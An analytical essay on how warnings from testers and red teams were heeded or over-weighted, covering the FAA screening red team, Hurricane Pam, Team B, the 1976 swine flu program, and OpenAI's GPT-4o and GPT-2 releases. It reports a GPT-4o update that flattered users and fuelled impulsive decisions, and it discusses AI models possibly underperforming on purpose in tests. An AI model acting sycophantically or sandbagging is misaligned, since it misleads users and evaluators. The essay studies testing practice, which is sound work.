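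At Frankfurt airport in 1996, screeners missed the device in all of the first 13 bags. The team paused for a few months to let the airlines improve, but the screeners then missed it in all of the next 18, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles federal whistleblower complaints. With no detections in 31 tests, the true detection rate for bags like these was probably below 10%. The Village Voice's *Fear of Flying* reports that by 1998 the team had got past security at San Francisco airport in 446 of 450 attempts.

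Bogdan Dzakovic, who had led some of the red team's tests, told the commission investigating the September 11 attacks that where an FAA field office reported that an airport caught 90% of test objects, the red team found that it caught about 10% (Dzakovic, 2003, *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*).

These findings reached many people who could have acted. The red team sent FAA security headquarters a written report after every trip. Dzakovic wrote to the head of the FAA in 1998 and later took the matter to the Transportation Department's Inspector General, Congress's audit agency and several congressional offices.

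The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) found that the FAA had responded by sending airlines letters of correction and imposing fines, but that headquarters did not track whether the airlines fixed the problems. Local FAA offices, which supervised the airports day to day, typically did not see the letters or the airlines' replies. When the Inspector General's staff ran their own tests after September 11, they found "an alarmingly high incidence of testing failures".

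Dzakovic accused managers of suppressing the results. He said they had told the team not to return to some airports, not to write up certain findings, and to announce some tests in advance. The Office of Inspector General found no evidence of a cover-up. It confirmed that a manager had ordered advance notice for tests of explosives-detection machines, but attributed the order to wasted trips to machines that were out of service. Failure rates were slightly higher after the order than before it. Dzakovic replied that most of the team had stopped giving notice, which would weaken that comparison.

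The two sides also disagree about Frankfurt, where Dzakovic said nobody took any action. According to the Inspector General, FAA staff trained the screeners with X-ray pictures of the bags they had missed, and Germany agreed to add more layers of security. The FAA had expected poor results and wanted them as evidence that Congress should pay for better scanners. Nobody told the red team about any of this, which may explain why its members believed nothing had happened.

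The Office of Special Counsel considered the Inspector General's findings reasonable and concluded that the program had been "grossly mismanaged". It added that the result was the same whether managers had suppressed or neglected the findings.

Of the four cases, the red team's work comes closest to meeting the whole definition, if it is read as a warning about weak airport screening. The findings were specific, they reached the right officials for years, and tracking repairs was clearly feasible. The FAA did act, but without producing lasting improvement.

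The work was much less specific as a warning about September 11 itself. Many of the tests involved bombs in baggage, but the hijackers' main weapons appear to have been short knives. FAA rules did not expressly ban blades under four inches, so even better screeners might have let those knives through. There were also many other warnings to sort through. Dzakovic told the commission that the FAA had issued 15 terrorism warnings to airlines in the year before the attacks.

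### Hurricane Pam

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees that can trap floodwater. After Hurricane Georges narrowly missed the city in 1998, Louisiana's emergency planners began working out what a direct hit would do. They asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money in August 2000, but FEMA didn't respond at the time. This history comes from *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's 2006 report on Katrina.

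The exercise finally took place in July 2004, when about 300 officials spent eight days planning for a fictional storm. Beriwal, whose company designed the exercise, compared its projections with what was known about Katrina in January 2006:

| | Projected for Pam | Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who left before the storm | 36% | 80% to 90% |
| People in public shelters before the storm | 55,000 | about 60,000 |
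| Buildings destroyed | 233,986 | about 250,000 homes |
| Schoolchildren displaced | 252,327 | more than 247,000 |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | about 1,100, with over 3,000 people missing |

Most of the projections were very close, but the projected number of deaths was far too high. It was about 15 times the real figure, even if everyone still missing is counted as dead. Beriwal attributes the difference largely to the evacuation, and thinks officials pressed for it partly because of the deaths projected for Pam. If so, the projection was wrong partly because people acted on it. But Beriwal also credits accurate weather forecasts and news coverage. Beriwal also had an interest in a favorable verdict.

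Officials at every level knew of the danger. In November 2003 the White House's deputy national security adviser, John Gordon, went to New Orleans for a detailed briefing on it and reported back. The Sun Journal (2005) quotes FEMA's director, Michael Brown, as "almost sure" that the material from the Pam exercise had not gone to the White House. Both accounts can be true, since Gordon visited eight months before the exercise.

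Planning continued slowly. FEMA postponed a follow-up workshop in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel. At another workshop in July 2005, participants estimated that their plan for moving survivors was less than 10% complete. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on August 27, two days before Katrina arrived. A FEMA briefing on the morning of the 27th predicted that Katrina would be worse than the simulated Hurricane Pam.

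Organizers had also dropped pre-storm evacuation from the exercise. FEMA witnesses told the Senate that other studies had already covered it. Senator Susan Collins, who led the inquiry, blamed funding cuts, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). Both probably played a part, because FEMA had called the original proposal too expensive and needed to cut something.

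The Pam exercise did improve the response. Rescue crews used a method that participants had devised, in which boats and helicopters dropped people off on the nearest high ground so that others could take them on to medical care. State and local officials told the Senate that ideas from Pam had reduced the harm. The Senate report agrees that the exercise helped, but concludes that it would have helped far more if officials had finished it earlier.

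Officials did not ignore the Hurricane Pam exercise as a whole, but they did ignore the shortage of buses. FEMA's regional office reported in May 2002 that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own, and the Pam workshops showed that survivors would need buses after the flood. Three years was long enough to sign contracts and train drivers, but no level of government arranged the buses.

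### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

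The main account of what happened is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that week. The company had combined several training changes that each looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the model did well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these comments but released it anyway, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

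The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. In a short trial, users would probably like either a flattering model or a better one, so their approval did little to show which OpenAI had built. Training had also rewarded the model for the same kind of approval, so the trial was not an independent check.

The testers' warning reached people who could act, and delaying the update would have been easy. But the warning was not specific, so this case does not meet the definition. Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote that OpenAI's "biggest miss" was trusting automated tests and user trials over its testers. That is a fair criticism of the decision, but the mistake is easier to see afterwards. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that odd models are common during development and that developers check hundreds of signals before a release. OpenAI has not published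 how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

Even so, OpenAI could have held the update back briefly, asked the testers what bothered them and written a quick test for it.

Nearly all the evidence about this case comes from OpenAI and its staff, who emphasize somewhat different causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a model designer at the company who said the instructions shipped with the update had unintended effects. In its longer account, OpenAI puts more weight on the training.

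### Why the warnings had so little effect

**Nobody had agreed on a response in advance.** The FAA's red team had no procedure for turning its reports into repairs. The Transportation Security Administration, which took over airport screening, set up a system that tracks each recommendation and follows up if officials don't reply in time. The Pam planners did write that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be ready 50 hours before the storm, but they assigned the buses to "Local/State/Federal" government, so each level could wait for the others.

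OpenAI had not decided beforehand what it would do if its testers and its measurements disagreed. It has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. That promise is only part of an if-then commitment, because OpenAI did not say how many testers have to object or how strongly.

**The testers had no authority.** The FAA decided it could not fine airlines over red-team findings, because the team's methods went beyond the standard tests that the airlines' screeners knew about, and only those easier tests had legal force. OpenAI's testers could give their opinion, but others decided on the release. Yarnell was much more senior, but the umpires still decided what his raid had achieved.

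Testers can also lose influence because their warnings were right. The Transportation Security Administration kept all former members of the FAA's red team out of its new testing program. The Office of Special Counsel objected that the Inspector General had faulted the team's managers, not its members.

**People explained the results away as artifacts of the exercise.** The clearest example is from 1932. American Heritage reports that the defenders claimed their battleships, which had been at sea, would have caught the carriers in a real war. The objection had some basis, because every exercise is artificial, but some of the artificial conditions had made the attack harder. Yarnell noted that safety rules had forced the carriers to launch much closer to the island than they would have in wartime.

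A better response to this kind of objection is to remove the artifact and repeat the test, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's attack on a browser.

The GPT-4o case is the only one that clearly shows decision-makers trusting numbers more than expert judgment. The FAA's red team had plenty of numbers, and they were worse for the airlines than the official test results. Pam's projections were also numerical, and the main obstacles there were money and unfinished work.

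Trusting numbers over testers' doubts is not always a mistake, because a tester who dislikes every new model gives no useful warning. A developer could check whether its testers' doubts predict problems by asking them to rate every update before release, including those that seem fine, and comparing the ratings with later user reports. If updates that felt "off" caused trouble much more often than the others, the developer would have good reason to delay the next update that felt that way.

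## Warnings that were given too much weight

People give a warning too much weight when they do or believe more than the evidence supported at the time. A precaution that turns out to be unnecessary doesn't prove that they did. Suppose a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is at least 5%. Someone who takes it 20 times, each time at exactly 5%, will need it once on average. All 20 decisions were right, though hindsight bias makes the other 19 look foolish.

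A warning can get too much weight because the finding is flawed, because people infer too much from it, or because they respond in a way they cannot scale back when better evidence arrives.

### Team B

In the 1960s, US intelligence agencies underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. In 1964 they expected it to have at most 700 launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371, according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, thought the agencies were still too complacent and proposed that outside experts assess the same secret data.

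George Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed in 1976. Two panels studied the technical questions of air defenses and missile accuracy. A third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet objectives. People usually mean this third panel when they say "Team B".

Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), describes the panel's job as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates suggested. It adds that the members were "deliberately selected" for their somber views. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, recalls officials telling him to "make as strong a case as you can" if he disagreed with the official estimate. The panel had twelve weeks. Nobody should have read the result as a best estimate, because a strong case can be made for an improbable conclusion.

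Team B accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", which meant assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. In its view, Soviet leaders wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983. Garthoff checked its more specific claims against what happened and found nearly all of them wrong:

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
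|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile long-range missile | The program would continue, with improved versions | The Soviet Union never deployed it |
| SS-20 medium-range missile | Easy to convert into a long-range missile | No conversions |
| Military effort | A relentless buildup | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of spending |

Garthoff had once worked on the official estimates, so he was not a neutral judge. But Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reached similar conclusions from a Soviet official's papers. In 1974 the US agencies thought that half the warheads on the newest Soviet missiles would land within about 470 meters of their targets. After Team B challenged that figure, the agencies generally assumed about 400 meters. The Soviet figure was 650 to 700 meters, so the revision moved the estimate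 further from the truth.

The error was also large for the improved missiles that the Soviet Union began testing in 1977. US agencies put their accuracy at 220 to 280 meters, while Soviet records show roughly 350 to 430. An error of this size matters more than it seems to. If half of all warheads land within a distance c of the target, the chance that one lands within a distance R is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/c)²)

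Suppose a warhead has to land within 300 meters of a missile silo to destroy it. If half of all warheads land within 250 meters of their target, two warheads destroy the silo 86% of the time. If half land within 390 meters, two warheads destroy it only 56% of the time.

Estimates like these supported the idea of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the 1980s when a Soviet first strike could destroy most American land-based missiles. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union in 1991 had barely reached the ability that US intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. Even a successful strike would have left the United States with its submarines and bombers.

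These mistakes alone do not show that anyone gave the warning too much weight, because the Soviet records were unavailable in 1976. Team B's reasoning about submarine detection is better evidence. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on new ways to detect American missile submarines, but US intelligence had not seen a working system. Team B wrote that this absence was "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one.

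The Soviet spending was a reason for concern, but the failure to find a working system was not. If there was a 20% chance that such a system existed, and US intelligence had only a 10% chance of noticing it if it did, then finding nothing should still have lowered the chance that it existed slightly, to about 18%. Team B had a stronger argument when it objected that the official estimate had treated the chance of Soviet success as practically zero.

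### How much Team B changed, and the case for it

People disagree about how much influence Team B had. Pipes writes that the official estimate changed to match the panel's views on all essential points, and that later estimates were better and influenced President Reagan's defense policy. Garthoff thinks the direct effect was small and that new evidence caused most of the later changes. Team B probably had more influence through the press, where its conclusions leaked in late 1976. Four years later, a critic in The New York Review of Books wrote that its arguments had "enormous consequences" for defense spending.

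Podvig links the wider fear of vulnerability to several weapons programs, including the MX missile. In 1983 a presidential commission concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It still recommended putting the MX in the existing silos that were supposed to be vulnerable. By then the program had supporters and purposes that no longer depended on the original warning.

Pipes complains that critics attacked the panel's motives and never asked whether its main conclusion was true. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that choosing sceptics was reasonable, since the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had been too low. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some habits Team B criticized, such as judging each weapons program in isolation, still distort American assessments.

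Team B was also partly right about Soviet thinking. Richard Betts, who wrote about the limits of intelligence warnings, later distinguished between how the Soviet military planned to fight a nuclear war and whether Soviet leaders wanted one. The military plans were offensive, as Team B said, but the leaders showed many signs of wanting to avoid nuclear war at almost any cost. Podvig's documents suggest that the missile program was mainly meant to survive an attack and strike back.

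The main fault was therefore in what Team B inferred from its evidence. It had real evidence of a buildup and of offensive military plans, but it wrote that this left "little reasonable doubt" about Soviet leaders' determination to gain superiority. A one-sided panel working for twelve weeks could not justify that much confidence.

### The 1976 swine flu program

In early 1976, flu spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey. One soldier left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Tests found a swine flu virus. Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote the government's report on the episode, told WNYC Studios that it was the type that caused the pandemic of 1918–19. Later blood tests suggested that as many as 230 soldiers had been infected.

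The virus could clearly pass from person to person, and few younger Americans were likely to be immune. But most of the infected soldiers had not become seriously ill, and nobody found the virus spreading outside the base.

On March 24, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccinations began in October and reached more than 40 million people by mid-December. The pandemic never came, and the government suspended the program that month because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyzes people and sometimes kills them.

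A 1979 study led by the epidemiologist Lawrence Schonberger counted 532 people who developed the syndrome after a recent vaccination, some of whom would have developed it anyway. The study estimated the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies roughly 400 extra cases. Officials could not have found an effect this rare by testing the vaccine beforehand. By the rule of three, a trial of 5,000 people with no cases would have ruled out only rates above about one in 1,700.

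The side effect is therefore poor evidence that the decision was wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg criticize officials for deciding too much too early and for not planning how they would reconsider. In March, officials had to decide quickly whether to order a vaccine, because making it would take months. They could have decided later whether to inject everyone, but they made both decisions together.

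One government adviser, Russell Alexander, had suggested making the vaccine and holding it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, Alexander spoke so mildly that other advisers barely remembered the suggestion. Supporters of immediate vaccination raised a serious objection, that flu might spread faster than health workers could give injections. That risk was a reason to decide before the flu season, but it didn't require a decision as early as March.

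By October the evidence against a pandemic was much stronger, because no outbreak had followed anywhere, even during the Southern Hemisphere's winter. Suppose the chance of a pandemic had been 10% in March, and a pandemic virus had an 80% chance of causing an outbreak by October. The absence of an outbreak would have lowered the chance of a pandemic to about 2%.

Vaccination might still have been worthwhile at 2%, given how many people a pandemic could kill, but nothing in the program required anyone to redo the calculation. In 1977 Congress's audit agency recommended setting points for formal reevaluation whenever health officials must act on very limited scientific data. Neustadt and Fineberg discuss this recommendation at the start of their closing chapter, *Reflections*.

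Congress returned to the program in August 1976 because vaccine makers could not get liability insurance. A mysterious illness had killed people who attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, and many feared it was swine flu. Tests ruled that out, but within days Congress passed a law that moved the liability to the government. During the insurance debate, Congress did not review whether the danger was still as great as it had seemed in March.

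The finding from Fort Dix was sound, and it was reasonable to infer a small chance of a pandemic. Ordering the vaccine was a reasonable precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. The mistake was committing the country to mass vaccination half a year before that decision was due, with no planned opportunity to reverse it.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, but withheld the full version. Synced (2019) reports that OpenAI feared misuse, such as generating fake news. OpenAI released a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months.

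OpenAI built in points at which it could reconsider the release. When it released the second-largest version in August, it planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that findings from its research partners or malicious use of the August version could change this. It released the full model in November.

By then, OpenAI had found that people considered the model's writing convincing, that others could fine-tune it for misuse, and that its output was hard to detect. But it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of uses such as spam and phishing. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. It also pointed out that determined people could build such a model themselves, and two researchers had already published their own version in August.

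The finding that GPT-2 could write convincing text held up, but the inference that this made it dangerous was weak. Convincing text is dangerous only if a shortage of it holds propagandists back, and they could already hire people to write it. OpenAI had no trial showing that GPT-2 would help them much. In 2024 it reported stopping several covert influence operations that had used its far stronger models and gained little extra audience from them. OpenAI was worried about a real kind of misuse, but GPT-2 was probably too weak for it to matter much.

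Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave another reason for the caution. He told MIT Technology Review that people building very powerful AI would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. On this view, GPT-2 let a developer practice releasing a model in stages and sharing it with partners while a mistake would still do little harm.

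This is a good argument for the staged release, whose main effect was to delay outside researchers by nine months, but a weaker one for the publicity. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". The publicity may have made later warnings somewhat less credible, though the evidence for a cry-wolf effect is mixed.

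The rehearsal argument could justify almost any precaution, so it also needs a limit. It works for GPT-2 because the delay was short, OpenAI had said what might change the plan, and it published what it learned. OpenAI gave the warning somewhat too much weight in its public statements, but much less in its actions.

### Testers who are rewarded for alarm

People who test AI models adversarially have some of Team B's incentives. A bug bounty usually pays only for successful attacks. A testing firm gets more attention for a dangerous result than for a clean one, and a red team that never finds anything may lose its budget. There is little direct evidence of how much these incentives distort AI testing.

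The overall picture can be misleading even when every tester is honest. Suppose 20 teams test a harmless model, and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one team raises an alarm is 88%. If only that team publishes, readers see its warning but not the other 19 results.

Testers may also repeat Team B's mistake of treating missing evidence as a sign of concealment. A model that fails a test might be underperforming on purpose, but the failure itself is not a sign that it is. Testers who suspect this need separate evidence, such as a much better score after fine-tuning.

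The usual reply is that independent review can correct this bias. A red team can argue for danger as forcefully as it likes, as long as someone with no stake in the result then weighs the argument. On submarine detection, even Team B wanted a review by experts of "indisputable neutrality".

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) supports much of this reply. The committee considered outside criticism of the estimates legitimate, but concluded that the choice of members for the panel on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" its outcome. It recommended that future panels represent a wider range of views and that the officials commissioning them supervise them more closely. The two technical panels had worked better, with real give-and-take between the outsiders and the agencies.

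Yet one of those technical panels studied missile accuracy, and the agencies' later estimate of it moved further from the truth. The committee had deliberately not judged which side was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected at the time that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is accurate. Soviet records support his objection, because they show that a review can follow a good procedure and still endorse a wrong number.

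Balancing alarmed testers against a developer that wants to release its model does not help much, because the truth may not lie between two biased positions. Both sides overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, so any compromise between their estimates of 400 and 470 meters would have been wrong.

Reviewers can also fail by agreeing too easily. Before announcing the swine flu program, President Ford asked a room of leading scientists for a show of hands, and all of them supported the program. Most were from outside the government, but many had similar training and fears, and voting publicly in front of him made it hard to object.

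Independent review therefore seems able to correct much of the bias, but only if reviewers see the testers' failed attempts as well as their successes, see the results for older models, and can state their doubts separately before they discuss them. Developers can also reduce the bias at its source by paying testers for careful work, regardless of what they find.

Such a review can catch a bad finding or an overconfident inference. It can correct an excessive response only if it happens while the decision can still be changed, so developers should set its date when they first act on the warning.
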